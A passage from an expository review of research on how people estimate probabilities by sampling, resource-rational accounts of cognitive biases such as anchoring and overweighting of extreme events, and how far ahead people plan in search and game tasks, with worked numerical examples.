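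(S + b) / (N + 2b)

where b sets the strength of the prior. With b = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of ⅔. If the event's probability in the person's own mental model is P, her average estimate is

(1 − 2d) P + d, with d = b / (N + 2b)

Her estimates therefore shift towards one half. With five samples and b = 1, her average estimate for an event with a probability of 90 per cent is 79 per cent.

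Zhu and colleagues also allow for a person drawing fewer samples when a question combines two events, since she has to check two things about each sample. Suppose the probability of frost is 10 per cent and the probability of both frost and ice is 9 per cent. If she draws five samples for the first question and three for the second, her estimates will average 21 and 25 per cent. On average, she will judge the combination more likely than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

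In Costello and Watts's rival model, *probability theory plus noise*, people report frequencies without correction but misread each sample with probability d. This model predicts the same average estimates for single events but different ones for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice on a frosty day, because misreading affects the count of frosty days as well as the count of icy ones.

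Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking 59 participants 40 questions about English weather, three times each. The questions used two pairs of closely related descriptions, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". The researchers combined the answers in ways that should give zero if a person's probabilities are consistent. For four of these combinations, the noise model predicted an average of zero, while the Bayesian sampler predicted positive results for the first pair and negative results for the second. Seven of the eight results differed reliably from zero, all in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicted. The Bayesian sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 participants, compared with 18 for the noise model and one for uncorrected frequencies.

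In a second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related events, the Bayesian sampler fitted 52 people best and the noise model 32. Individual answers supported the Bayesian sampler less strongly than the averages did. It had the advantage when both models could use at most 17 samples, but in the second experiment the noise model fitted more people once the limit reached 24. Zhu and colleagues add that a modified noise model could match all of the Bayesian sampler's average predictions.

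### Measuring the number of samples

These results show that a sampling model's good fit may reveal little about how people think if researchers can choose N after seeing the data. In *decision by sampling*, for example, a person compares an option's payoffs and probabilities with those of the alternative, or with remembered ones, and counts the favourable comparisons. When *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) fitted this model to choices between gambles, the best version required only one favourable comparison to make a choice. That is consistent with the argument for few samples, but the researchers adjusted this number and two others to fit the choices.

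Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, instead estimated N from how much a person's answers vary when she hears the same question again. An added error of constant size would make all answers equally variable. Uncorrected sampling gives a variance of P(1 − P)/N, which is greatest for even odds and falls to zero for impossible or certain events. For the Bayesian sampler, if m is the person's average answer, the variance is

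m(1 − m)/N − d(1 − d)/N

The noise model has only the first term. The second term arises because the Bayesian sampler adjusts the estimate after counting. Someone who never samples an event will always estimate its probability as d, so her average estimate is above zero but her estimates do not vary.

Sundh and colleagues found the negative term in all four experiments they analysed, two of which came from the 2020 paper. They estimated the sample size, N, at 2.7, 6.7, 3.1 and 6.4. The earlier fitting method had given medians of 10 and 48 for the first two experiments. In simulations with known sample sizes, the earlier method overestimated N by about 20 on average. The new method overestimated it by less than one on average, although its estimates were still off by about seven, some too high and some too low. Evidence for individuals was limited because each question appeared only three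 times. The negative term was statistically significant for 76 of the 323 participants.

*Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) reviews other possible reasons for variable behaviour, including changing tastes, errors in assessing the options and slips in carrying out a choice. Sundh and colleagues argue that slips and misunderstandings add variance, so they would hide the negative term rather than create it. This is a good reason to think sampling contributes to probability judgements, though it does not rule out other influences. The method does not work for choices between two options, because someone who takes the bridge on 70 per cent of trips has the same variance whether she is sampling, changing her mind about what she wants or taking a wrong turn. Separating these explanations requires other evidence, such as decision times.

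### Inferring values from sampled choices

An observer who wants to infer values also needs to know the number of samples. Suppose the driver imagines k trips, averages the time difference between the routes and takes the one that seems faster. If the imagined differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five minutes, she chooses the better route with probability

Φ( D√k / 5 )

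where D is the true average difference in minutes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of one minute with 25 samples gives 84 per cent, and so does a difference of five minutes with a single sample. An observer who assumed one sample in both cases would overestimate the smaller difference fivefold. A single correction for each person would not solve the problem, because people may think longer about important decisions and less when they are in a hurry. Decision times could help the observer estimate k, but only if he also knew how long each sample takes.

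## Cognitive biases explained by limited computation

Deciding from a few samples makes a person's choices variable. It can also skew those choices in a consistent direction if the person starts from a poor first guess or tends to imagine some outcomes more than others. Psychologists call consistent departures from logic, probability theory or expected utility *cognitive biases*. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed several of these biases to heuristics, fast mental rules that sometimes mislead. Researchers have since reported dozens more biases and proposed so many heuristics that, as Lieder and Griffiths point out, it is often difficult to predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

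Resource-rational theorists explain many biases on this list as errors that even the best procedure would produce, once the time and effort of thinking are counted. Lieder and Griffiths accept other explanations for some biases, including the gambler's fallacy, which may arise because laboratory tasks differ from the environments people are used to.

Lieder (2020), summarizing his thesis, writes that his work refutes the view that anchoring and availability biases show people to be fundamentally irrational. This claim needs more evidence. Even if an efficient procedure can produce a bias, people may acquire that bias in some other way, and people who do use the procedure may still stop too early or too late.

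### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. People who had seen a higher number then gave higher estimates of the share. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, called the *anchor*, and adjust too little.

*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) models a person's adjustments away from an anchor as steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo. If the person takes only a few steps, the answer stays near the anchor. In the fuller version, *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017), the person takes the number of steps that minimises the expected penalty for error plus the penalty for time spent.

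Suppose someone estimates the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. She starts from 100°C and adjusts toward 80°C, where her knowledge of altitude would eventually lead her. On average, each adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining distance, so the first brings her 5 degrees closer and the seventh only 0.9. If she loses one point per degree of error and one per adjustment, she should stop after six adjustments, at 83.6°C. If she loses three points per adjustment, she should stop after two, at 91.3°C. If she still loses three points per adjustment but now loses two per degree of error, she should make five adjustments and answer 84.7°C.

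A person making an estimate does not know in advance how far she is from the right answer, so the model uses the same number of adjustment steps for a whole class of questions. After six steps, her estimate is always off by about 18 per cent of the original distance, so an anchor twice as far away leaves twice the error. Earlier experiments found that the bias grows with distance in this way, although more slowly once the anchor becomes absurd. They also found that people adjust less under time pressure, when distracted or after drinking alcohol.

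Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, varied the two costs directly. Online participants saw ten past departure times for a bus and then predicted when it would leave on other days. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent. In some conditions participants lost 30 points per second, and in some they lost 10 points per unit of error. The first experiment, with 24 usable participants, supplied no anchor, so the researchers estimated one from the answers. In the second, with 43, participants first said whether the bus would leave before or after a given time. The percentages show how far participants moved from their estimated starting point towards the actual departure time:

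| Condition | No anchor supplied | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors penalised | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| Time free, errors free | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| Time penalised, errors penalised | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| Time penalised, errors free | 19.6 | 24.5 |

Both effects were in the predicted direction in both experiments. The differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages, because departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would not have reached 100%.

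Other details fit less well. When participants lost points for time but not for errors, an instant guess would have earned the most, yet they still moved a fifth to a quarter of the way. The supplied anchors were a full bus interval apart, which was 20 minutes in the researchers' sample story, but the starting points estimated from the answers were 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, so participants seem not to have started from the supplied number alone. Because the experiments used only two levels of each penalty, they also cannot show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of answering, as Lieder and colleagues acknowledge.

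The model explains why people stop adjusting, but not why they would start from a random number. Lieder and colleagues suggest that in ordinary conversation, a number in a question is often a clue to the answer. Starting from such a number is therefore sensible in general, but it doesn't help when the number comes from a wheel of fortune.

### Extreme events

People also overestimate the frequency of dramatic events and give them too much weight in decisions, a form of availability bias. *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) gives the example that 38 per cent of Americans said the September 11 attacks had made them less likely to travel overseas. News coverage could also explain that figure, since it brings attacks to mind regardless of how people sample possible outcomes.

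*The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making* argues for the extra sampling of extreme outcomes that Vul and colleagues also suggested. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, develop this into a model called *utility-weighted sampling*. It uses a statistical technique, importance sampling, in which the sampler draws some outcomes more often than they occur and then gives each of those draws less weight. For a large sample, the most efficient probability of drawing outcome o is proportional to

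p(o) | u(o) − ū |

where p(o) is the outcome's real probability, u(o) its utility and ū the average utility. The person is trying to estimate ū in the first place, so she would need a rough substitute, such as the average from similar decisions.

A mountain pass might save a driver one minute on 99 winter mornings in 100. On the other morning, snow traps her, which is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. She would lose nine minutes on average by taking the pass, so she should avoid it. If she imagines three mornings in proportion to their real frequency, she has a 97 per cent chance of imagining no snow and taking the pass. Under the formula, she always imagines each outcome half the time when only two are possible. She then weights a clear morning by 0.99/0.5 and a snowy one by 0.01/0.5 and takes the weighted average. A single snowy morning among the three is enough to make her avoid the pass,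 which she does 87.5 per cent of the time.

The method has drawbacks. If snow delayed her by only an hour, taking the pass would save 0.39 minutes on average, but she would still avoid it half the time. She would lose about 0.2 minutes per morning this way, much less than she saves when the danger is serious. The weights fully correct the imbalance only over many samples. If she judged the frequency of snow by how often she imagined it, she would also greatly overestimate it.

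According to *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, the model explains biases in frequency judgements, in memory, and in choices between gambles that people have experienced or read about. It can produce both fear of flying and enthusiasm for lotteries for the same reason: plane crashes and jackpots are both far from the average outcome.

### Reference points and repeated choices

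*Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) reviews two further biases that may come from limits on information. One is *reference dependence*, judging an outcome by comparison with what is usual. If the brain can represent only a limited number of levels of value, it should use every level equally often to convey as much information as possible, and so make the finest distinctions among the values it meets most. As the number of levels grows, the best internal score for an outcome approaches the share of usual outcomes that are worse.

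Suppose a commuter's drives follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25 minutes and a standard deviation of 5, and each drive's score is the share of her drives that take longer. A 25-minute drive scores 0.50 and a 27-minute drive scores 0.34. Drives of 35 and 37 minutes score 0.023 and 0.008, so the same two minutes make about a tenth as much difference. If her drives varied twice as much, the gap between 25 and 27 minutes would roughly halve. With the original standard deviation, a 30-minute drive scores 0.16, but it would score 0.84 if she moved somewhere with an average drive of 35 minutes.

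Experiments support all three patterns. People distinguish values less well far from the average and when values vary widely, and they like the same outcome more when it exceeds what they are used to. Bhui and colleagues connect the score with decision by sampling, since people can estimate the score by counting favourable comparisons with remembered outcomes. They cite evidence that this process predicts choices for money better than versions of the theory that maximise accuracy or reward. This supports the idea that people use comparisons but leaves some doubt about whether the comparisons are the best way to obtain reward.

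The other bias is *perseveration*, repeating earlier choices whether or not they brought a reward. Bhui and colleagues derive it from the rational inattention rule, with β in place of 1/λ, since P0 makes a person more likely to choose the options she chooses most often overall. If she picks an option 20 per cent of the time overall, and today it is better than the others by one unit, she will choose it 83 per cent of the time when β is 3 but only 29 per cent when β is 0.5. Repetition should therefore increase when attention is scarce. To save attention, she may also take a longer route with fewer turns, because she is less likely to get lost on it.

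### Raising the stakes

If people make biased judgements because further thought isn't worth the effort, paying them more should reduce the bias. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first did a task that tested for one bias, without a bonus, and then a task that tested for another, with a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

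The tasks covered four biases. One question on base-rate neglect involved a disease that affects 1 per cent of women and a test that detects 80 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8 per cent chance of having the disease, but people usually guess far higher. The Wason selection task asked which cards a person must turn over to check a rule. The Cognitive Reflection Test included a problem in which a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In the anchoring task, students compared an unknown quantity with a number based on their phone number and year of birth, then estimated the quantity.

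With the $130 bonus, students spent about 40 per cent longer on each question, but their accuracy hardly changed. Of the six tasks, which included abstract and more familiar versions of two problems, only the Cognitive Reflection Test showed a statistically significant improvement over the $1.30 bonus, of about 0.2 standard deviations. In the other five, the data ruled out gains larger than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Error rates with the larger bonus still ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. Sixty-eight researchers and students had forecast average improvements of 25 per cent from no bonus to the small one and another 25 per cent from the small to the large.

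This is strong evidence against low effort as the general cause of biases, because students who were offered a hundred times more pay thought for longer but did little better. Enke and colleagues suggest that the problems were conceptually too difficult. The Wason task supports this view, since 14 per cent of students solved the abstract version while 57 per cent solved an equivalent problem about checking drinkers' ages in a bar, a much larger difference than the increase in pay made.

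A resource-rational model limits which operations a mind can perform as well as how many. Lieder and Griffiths give Bayes' theorem as an example of an operation that may be unavailable. A person who lacks the right method has little reason to keep thinking.

The anchoring results differ from those of the bus experiment for a similar reason. One question in Nairobi asked how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and only answers within two minutes of the correct one earned the bonus. Students who did not know the answer could not work it out by adjusting a guess, and moving halfway towards it earned nothing. Participants in the bus experiment had relevant information, and in the error-penalty conditions every improvement could earn points. Earlier studies also found that incentives increased adjustment mainly when people chose their own anchor or knew in which direction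 to move. The stopping model therefore still holds where further thought helps, but an observer cannot assume that important decisions are free of anchoring.

### Costs chosen after the fact

This defence makes the general principle hard to test, because it fits whether or not a bias shrinks when stakes rise. A researcher can say that thinking took effort if the bias shrinks, and that the mind lacked the necessary operation if it doesn't. Individual answers are just as easy to fit. For example, an estimate of 91.3°C for the boiling point of water on Everest fits a penalty of three points per adjustment and one per degree of error, but it fits penalties of six and two equally well.

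The principle alone is therefore hard to reject, but a model that specifies its operations and their costs is easier to test. In the bus experiment, the researchers set the costs of time and error, so they could not choose values afterwards to fit the results. The test for improving attention cycles showed that some patterns of choice are inconsistent with any information cost.

A model can also predict behaviour that nobody has described. Lieder and Griffiths report a computer search for the best strategies in a task where people uncover the payoffs of several bets before choosing one. When the stakes were low and one outcome was very probable, the search produced a new strategy of checking each bet's payoff for that outcome and choosing the first bet whose payoff is high enough. In a later experiment, people used this strategy in the problems for which it was best.

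Resource-rational explanations can also fail. In simple perceptual decisions, such as judging which way most of a set of dots are moving, Holmes and Cohen found that people gather more evidence than would maximise their reward per unit of time. A modeller could fit this result by assuming that people also dislike making mistakes, but she would need to measure that dislike separately for it to explain the result.

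### Finding the best procedure

Another objection is that finding the best way to think may be harder than the original problem. For anchoring, this difficulty is modest because a person needs to learn only roughly how many adjustments to make. Participants in the bus experiment made 25 predictions with feedback in each condition, so they could have tried answering faster or slower and kept whichever earned more points.

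Strategies with several kinds of step are much harder to optimise. If a strategy assigns one of five mental operations to each of 20 states of knowledge, there are 5²⁰ possible strategies, or about 95 trillion. Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution and learning do most of the search beforehand, which spares the person an endless regress of thinking about how to think but does not make the search itself easier. They accept that a separate heuristic for every situation would be too demanding and that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics.

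The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed a shortcut in which a person compares the immediate benefit of the next mental operation with the time and effort it takes, and ignores the operations that might follow. The shortcut predicted how people searched for information in an experiment, including where they searched poorly. It can fail when facts are useful only in combination. For example, suppose a ferry would save a commuter time only if it is running and has space. If neither fact alone would persuade her to take it, she would check neither.

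These replies make resource rationality more plausible as an approximation. They also weaken its predictions, because a model of approximately optimal thinking can fit almost any error unless it specifies how close to the optimum people should be.

### A unified model and a catalogue of biases

A machine that infers what people want could use a resource-rational model to account for many biases with a few parameters that describe limits on computation, instead of correcting for each bias separately. The model would also predict how the biases change with time pressure, incentives and experience. With separate corrections, the machine would have to work out which biases apply, how strongly and in what combination. Ten biases that may each be present or absent already give 1,024 combinations.

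The existing models only partly achieve this. The anchoring model penalizes time, the model of extreme events limits the number of samples, and the other two limit information. All four use the same method of derivation, but a learner would gain more if a computational constraint measured in one task predicted a bias in another. Neither the bus experiment nor the Nairobi study tested this. The learner would also need to know which methods a person lacks, since a penalty on thinking, whatever its size, would not explain most of the errors in Nairobi.

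Where such a model is accurate, it can separate a bias from a preference that looks similar. For example, two drivers might both avoid the mountain pass. For the first, snow means an hour's delay and nothing more. The second finds being trapped as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. Both fit the catalogue description that people overweight rare disasters. Under utility-weighted sampling, the first driver takes the pass 50 per cent of the time if she imagines three mornings and 75 per cent if she imagines nine. For the second driver, the figure falls from 12.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Giving both more time to think would therefore reveal which one really wants to avoid the pass.

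## How far ahead people plan and what they consider

The drivers at the mountain pass had one choice, but most plans are sequences of choices. If the commuter can turn left, turn right or go straight at each of eleven junctions, she has 177,147 possible sequences. She cannot imagine them all, so she has to limit how far ahead she looks, which sequences she considers, or both.

### Depth-limited search

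In *depth-limited search*, a person adds up the rewards she expects over the next h steps and uses a rough estimate for everything after that. The number h is her planning horizon, or depth. If every action has a certain outcome and later rewards count in full, she gives a sequence the value

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_h + V̂(s_h)

where s_h is the state she would reach after h steps and V̂ is her rough estimate of what she could gain from there. She then takes the first action of the best sequence. If her estimate were perfect, looking one step ahead would be enough. If she looked all the way to the end, she would not need an estimate.

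Suppose a courier has time for three more moves, each of which earns her a fee or costs her a toll. She goes left or right first and has two options at each later step. The amounts are in pounds:

| First move | Second move | Options for third move | Total after two moves | Best total after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, +4 | +3 | −6 or −5 | 7 | 2 |
| Left, +4 | +1 | −2 or +1 | 5 | 6 |
| Right, +1 | −8 | +18 or 0 | −7 | 11 |
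| Right, +1 | +2 | +1 or −1 | 3 | 4 |

If she looks two moves ahead and counts everything after that as zero, the best total is £7 on the left and £3 on the right, so she goes left. If she looks three moves ahead, the best totals are £6 and £11, so she goes right. The difference on the right is an £18 delivery that follows the £8 toll, which she misses when she looks only two moves ahead. A better estimate of what follows the second move could replace looking a third move ahead. If she remembered that crossing the toll bridge usually leads to about £15 of work, she would value that sequence at £8 and go right after looking only two moves ahead.

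An observer who knew the other amounts and assumed that she looked three moves ahead would wrongly infer from a left turn that the delivery was worth less than £13 to her.

### Stopping at a large loss

A person can also save effort by *pruning*, which means abandoning a branch of the tree without following it to the end. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people prune when they come to a large loss. Forty-six volunteers learned a network of six boxes, where pressing one of two keys moved them from each box to one of two others. Each move then brought a gain or loss of 20 pence, a gain of 140 pence or a large loss. Participants tried to earn as much as they could in a set number of moves, from two to eight, which gave between 4 and 256 possible sequences.

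The large loss was 140 pence for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. In the 140-pence group, pruning did not reduce earnings, because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the loss. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes included the loss because a large gain followed it, so people who pruned in those cases earned less.

In the model that Huys and colleagues fitted, a person may stop searching after any move. The value of an action is

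r + (1 − γ) × (value of the best next action)

where γ is the probability of stopping. It takes one value after a large loss and another after all other moves. If the courier's γ is always 0.2, she values going left at £5.44 and going right at £6.12, so she goes right. If γ rises to 0.6 after the £8 toll, the value of going right falls to £3.24 and she goes left.

A model with full search predicted 77 per cent of participants' choices. The best model predicted 91 per cent and included both stopping probabilities and an attraction to boxes that had paid well. The estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere for 40 of the 46 participants.

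The tendency to prune did not differ detectably between the groups, even though pruning cost some of them money. Huys and colleagues therefore describe it as a reflex. This counts against the idea that people adjust their search to each task, although a modest adjustment would be hard to detect with about 15 people per group. A fixed pruning rule might still save effort in everyday life, where a large gain seldom comes directly after a large loss, but the experiment did not test that.

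Pruning is easy to mistake for a strong dislike of losses. A courier might avoid a toll bridge because she hates paying tolls or because she stops thinking a route through once she imagines paying one. Huys and colleagues compared these explanations by fitting a separate weight to each gain and loss in their model. Participants weighed the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but including pruning still improved the model's fit. An observer who ignored pruning would overestimate how much participants disliked losing money.

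### Falling back on habit

When people stop searching ahead, they need to estimate the value of the steps they haven't considered. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people base this estimate on habit, meaning a stored value that reflects how much reward an action has brought before. A person plans k steps ahead and adds the habitual value of the best action at that point. She acts purely from habit when k = 0 and relies entirely on planning when k is large.

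Thirty people played about 400 rounds of a game with three stages. At the first stage they chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one second-stage state 70 per cent of the time and to another 30 per cent of the time. A second choice led, with the same probabilities, to one of two final states. Only one of the four final states held a reward, which stayed there for about five rounds before moving. Half the participants had two seconds for each response and the other half had 0.7 seconds.

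After a rewarded round, a person's first choice depends on how far ahead they plan. A full planner wants to return to the same final state. Someone who plans one step and then relies on habit wants to return to the same second-stage state, because it led to a reward. Someone acting purely from habit repeats their previous first choice.

| Last round's transitions | Full planning | One step, then habit | Habit only |
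|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

In both groups, the model that best explained the first choice was a weighted mixture of full planning and a shallower strategy of planning one step and then relying on habit. Adding pure habit to the mixture did not improve the fit. The shallower strategy had more weight in the group with less time. At the second stage, where only one step remained to plan, the weight on habit was 0.37 in the group given two seconds and 0.59 in the group given 0.7 seconds. Participants who planned less at one stage also tended to plan less at the other.

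These results show why the estimate at the end of a search matters. All the rewards in this game were at the final stage, so a person who looked one step ahead and counted later rewards as zero would have had no reason to prefer either picture. The results also suggest that a single number may not describe how far ahead someone plans, even within one task. The model averages the values from two depths, but a person who switched between depths from round to round might produce a similar pattern.

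### Best-first search in a board game

A planner also has to decide which branch to explore next. *Breadth-first search* examines every possible first move, then every second move, and so on. *Depth-first search* follows one sequence to the end before trying another. *Best-first search* extends whichever sequence looks most promising so far. In the courier's case, best-first search would explore everything on the left before looking past the first move on the right. According to *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Newell and Simon found that people solving problems usually plan by *progressive deepening*, following one sequence in depth and then starting again from the beginning.

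*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied search in a harder task, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

The model scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces, multiplying each count by a weight and adding up the results. It then refines this score by best-first search. Suppose Black is considering two moves, with initial scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model searches the first move further and finds three replies for White, which would leave Black with 0.3, 4.8 or 5.2. White will presumably choose the reply that is worst for Black, so the first move's score drops to 0.3 and the model searches the second move next. The model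 also prunes moves with low scores, adds random noise to its scores and leaves out some patterns at random, as an inattentive player might overlook them.

In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41 per cent of the moves that researchers had not used to fit it, far more than random guessing among the empty squares would. Its predicted response times had an average correlation of 0.35 with the real ones. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the model searched had a correlation of 0.54 with the squares players looked at. The agreement with response times and eye movements is the best evidence that players were searching a tree, because the researchers had fitted the model only to moves.

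Van Opheusden and colleagues measured planning depth as the length of the line of play that the model considers best for both sides. Thirty people played over five sessions, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move in total. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and overlooking fewer patterns accounted for 46, while slightly worse pattern weights caused a small loss. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth rose by about 0.9 moves between their first 20 games and their fifth set of 20. These users also learned better pattern weights.

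When another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned about 0.6 moves deeper with 20 seconds than with 5. They did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time. An observer who knew only how long a player had thought could therefore misjudge how good the player's move was.

The increase in planning depth with practice is more certain than the depth itself. The model gave depths of four to six moves, more than players reported or some earlier studies had found, partly because it often keeps searching after its decision has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell, but they could not determine the stopping threshold from players' choices. Depth still increased with expertise across a range of thresholds.

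People may search much less in games they have never played. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) compares an "Expert Gamer" based on the four-in-a-row model with an "Intuitive Gamer" that searches less deeply and judges positions more simply. The Expert Gamer expands 636 positions per move and looks about five moves ahead. The study concludes that people reason about new games with fast, shallow simulation.

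### Planning as a second decision problem

The four-in-a-row model stops searching at random, whereas a resource-rational planner would stop when further search was no longer worth the extra thinking. Deciding how to search, or metareasoning, is then a decision problem of its own, which researchers can formalize with the same mathematics as the original problem.

The state is no longer a place in the world. It is a belief state b, which records what the person has worked out about the tree so far. Her actions are computations, such as imagining what she would gain at a particular place, and she can also stop. Each computation costs c. When she stops, she follows the plan that looks best and expects to gain U(b). The highest value she can achieve from b is

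V(b) = max{ U(b), max over k of [ −c + Σ P(b′ | b, k) V(b′) ] }

where k is a computation and P(b′ | b, k) is the probability that it leads to the new belief state b′. The *value of a computation* is what she can expect to gain by doing it instead of stopping now:

VOC(k) = −c + Σ P(b′ | b, k) V(b′) − U(b)

She should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value.

For example, suppose one route is worth 5 points. Another has a single stop whose reward is equally likely to be −10, −5, +5 or +10. On average the stop is worth 0, so without further thought she would take the known route and gain 5. If she works out the stop's reward first, she changes her mind only if it is +10. She then expects

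¾ × 5 + ¼ × 10 = 6.25

so the computation is worth 1.25 − c. If the known route were worth 0, the computation would be worth 3.75 − c, because the choice would be closer. If the known route were worth 10, the computation could not improve her choice and would be a waste of effort.

The calculation is harder when one computation prepares the way for another. Suppose the known route is worth 10, the other route has two unknown stops of the same kind, and c is 0.5. Working out one stop can at best make the routes look equal, so someone who considered only the immediate benefit would value it at −0.5 and stop. But if the first stop turns out to be +10, working out the next one is worth 3.25 after its cost. If the first is +5, the next is worth 0.75. Each of these outcomes has a probability of one quarter, so the true value of the first computation is

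−0.5 + ¼ × 3.25 + ¼ × 0.75 = 0.5

and she should do it. The *myopic* rule, which counts only immediate benefits as Gabaix and Laibson's shortcut does, fails here.

### Experiments with hidden rewards

A team based mainly at Princeton University compared people with this standard in four experiments published in 2022. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web and collected the rewards along a route of three moves. The rewards were hidden, but participants could reveal them one at a time by clicking, and each click caused a three-second delay. Each click stood for one computation, and the delay was one reason to limit the number of computations.

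The researchers calculated the optimal clicking strategy and compared it with the myopic rule and with 48 simpler models. Each simpler model used breadth-first, depth-first or best-first search, with any combination of four ways to save effort: accepting a good enough route, stopping once one route was far enough ahead, pruning poor routes and limiting depth.

In the first experiment, every reward was equally likely to be −10, −5, +5 or +10, and participants could click only on places next to the start or next to a place they had already revealed. The optimal strategy resembled best-first search. The 95 participants earned only 0.92 points per round less than the maximum possible with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. About 82 per cent of their clicks extended a route that was currently the best or tied for best, compared with 52 per cent for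 random clicks. Behaviour was closest to the optimal model for 45 participants, to a best-first model for 41 and to another model for nine.

Participants usually stopped planning when one route was well ahead of the next best, as in the optimal strategy, but they responded less to the size of the lead than was optimal. The value of the best route also influenced when they stopped, which suggests some satisficing.

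The next experiment, with 298 people, changed where the large rewards and losses could be. Breadth-first search was nearly optimal when they could occur only at the first place on each path, depth-first search when they could occur only at the last place, and best-first search when they could occur anywhere. Participants changed their search to suit the task. For example, when the large rewards and losses were at the end, they clicked past small early losses to reach the last place. The optimal model fitted best in the first two tasks, but a best-first model fitted better in the third.

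In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any place at any time. When the largest rewards were at the end, they usually started there and worked backwards. When rewards were similar throughout, starting with the first or second place on a path was equally good, but people strongly preferred the first. In that condition, 92 per cent of their clicks were on a place that followed one they had already revealed, compared with 76 per cent for the optimal strategy. This preference for thinking forwards lowered their performance only slightly.

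The forward preference also appeared in the final experiment, in which 93 people planned road trips and typed the names of cities to see hotel prices. The optimal model predicted their searches best only after the researchers added this preference. Without the preference, breadth-first search predicted them better. People sometimes looked up a city out of order, more often when this was more useful.

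The optimal model gave the best fit in seven of the eight conditions, counting the versions with a forward preference. This is good evidence that people can adapt their planning to a task, and it is hard to explain with any one of the simpler rules. The myopic rule generally performed poorly, so it is not clear how people come so close to the optimum. The task also made planning easier, because the screen kept showing every reward that participants had revealed, the webs were small, and participants practised with immediate feedback.

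These differences may explain why the participants in the pruning experiment adapted less. They had to remember the routes between boxes and keep running totals in their heads. Best-first search tends to abandon a path after a large loss, because the loss makes the path look less promising. Some apparent pruning could therefore result from searching in a sensible order, but that would not explain why people pruned just as much when it cost them money.

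Online chess games provide evidence about planning without clicks or artificial delays. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) reports that players thought longer in positions where further computation was more useful. The relationship was stronger among better players, so skill may include knowing when further thought is useful.

### Adjusting depth to the problem

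In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked whether people also plan further ahead when a problem requires it. Participants drew a path on a phone screen to collect every gem in a grid without visiting any point twice. They had 60 seconds for each of 90 problems and earned more points for finishing sooner. The analysis covered the 65 of the 160 recruits who tried at least 80 problems.

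Here depth means the number of gems in the current plan. A planner of depth 1 takes the shortest path to the nearest gem and then plans again, while a planner of depth 5 looks for the shortest path through five gems. Some problems could be solved at depth 1, but on others a depth-1 planner reached a dead end. The hardest required depth 8.

Eluchans and colleagues ran planners of all eight depths 500 times on each problem. They compared the number of gems each planner collected with the number that participants collected before first turning back. In each group of problems, the planner with the minimum depth required was most often the best match to people. A model that always used this minimum also described people better than any model with a fixed depth.

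This supports the idea that people adjust their planning depth, but there are two reasons for caution. A planner that is too shallow for a problem cannot solve it, so anyone who solves it on the first attempt will resemble a deeper planner, whatever method they used. Also, when Eluchans and colleagues added random errors to the planners, the fit improved, but the adaptive model no longer did detectably better than a planner that always used depth 8.

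Planners that sometimes moved completely at random fitted people's behavior better than planners that followed the Boltzmann-rational rule, and the best-fitting error rate rose with the planning depth a problem required. People made more errors when the right answer was harder to find, which the rule does not predict.

The experiment does not show how people knew how deeply to plan. They might have judged the difficulty from a rough impression of the grid that left out irrelevant details. Or they might have started with a shallow search and extended it until they found a path that seemed to work. Eluchans and colleagues suggest recording eye movements to tell these possibilities apart.

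## Simplified mental models of a task

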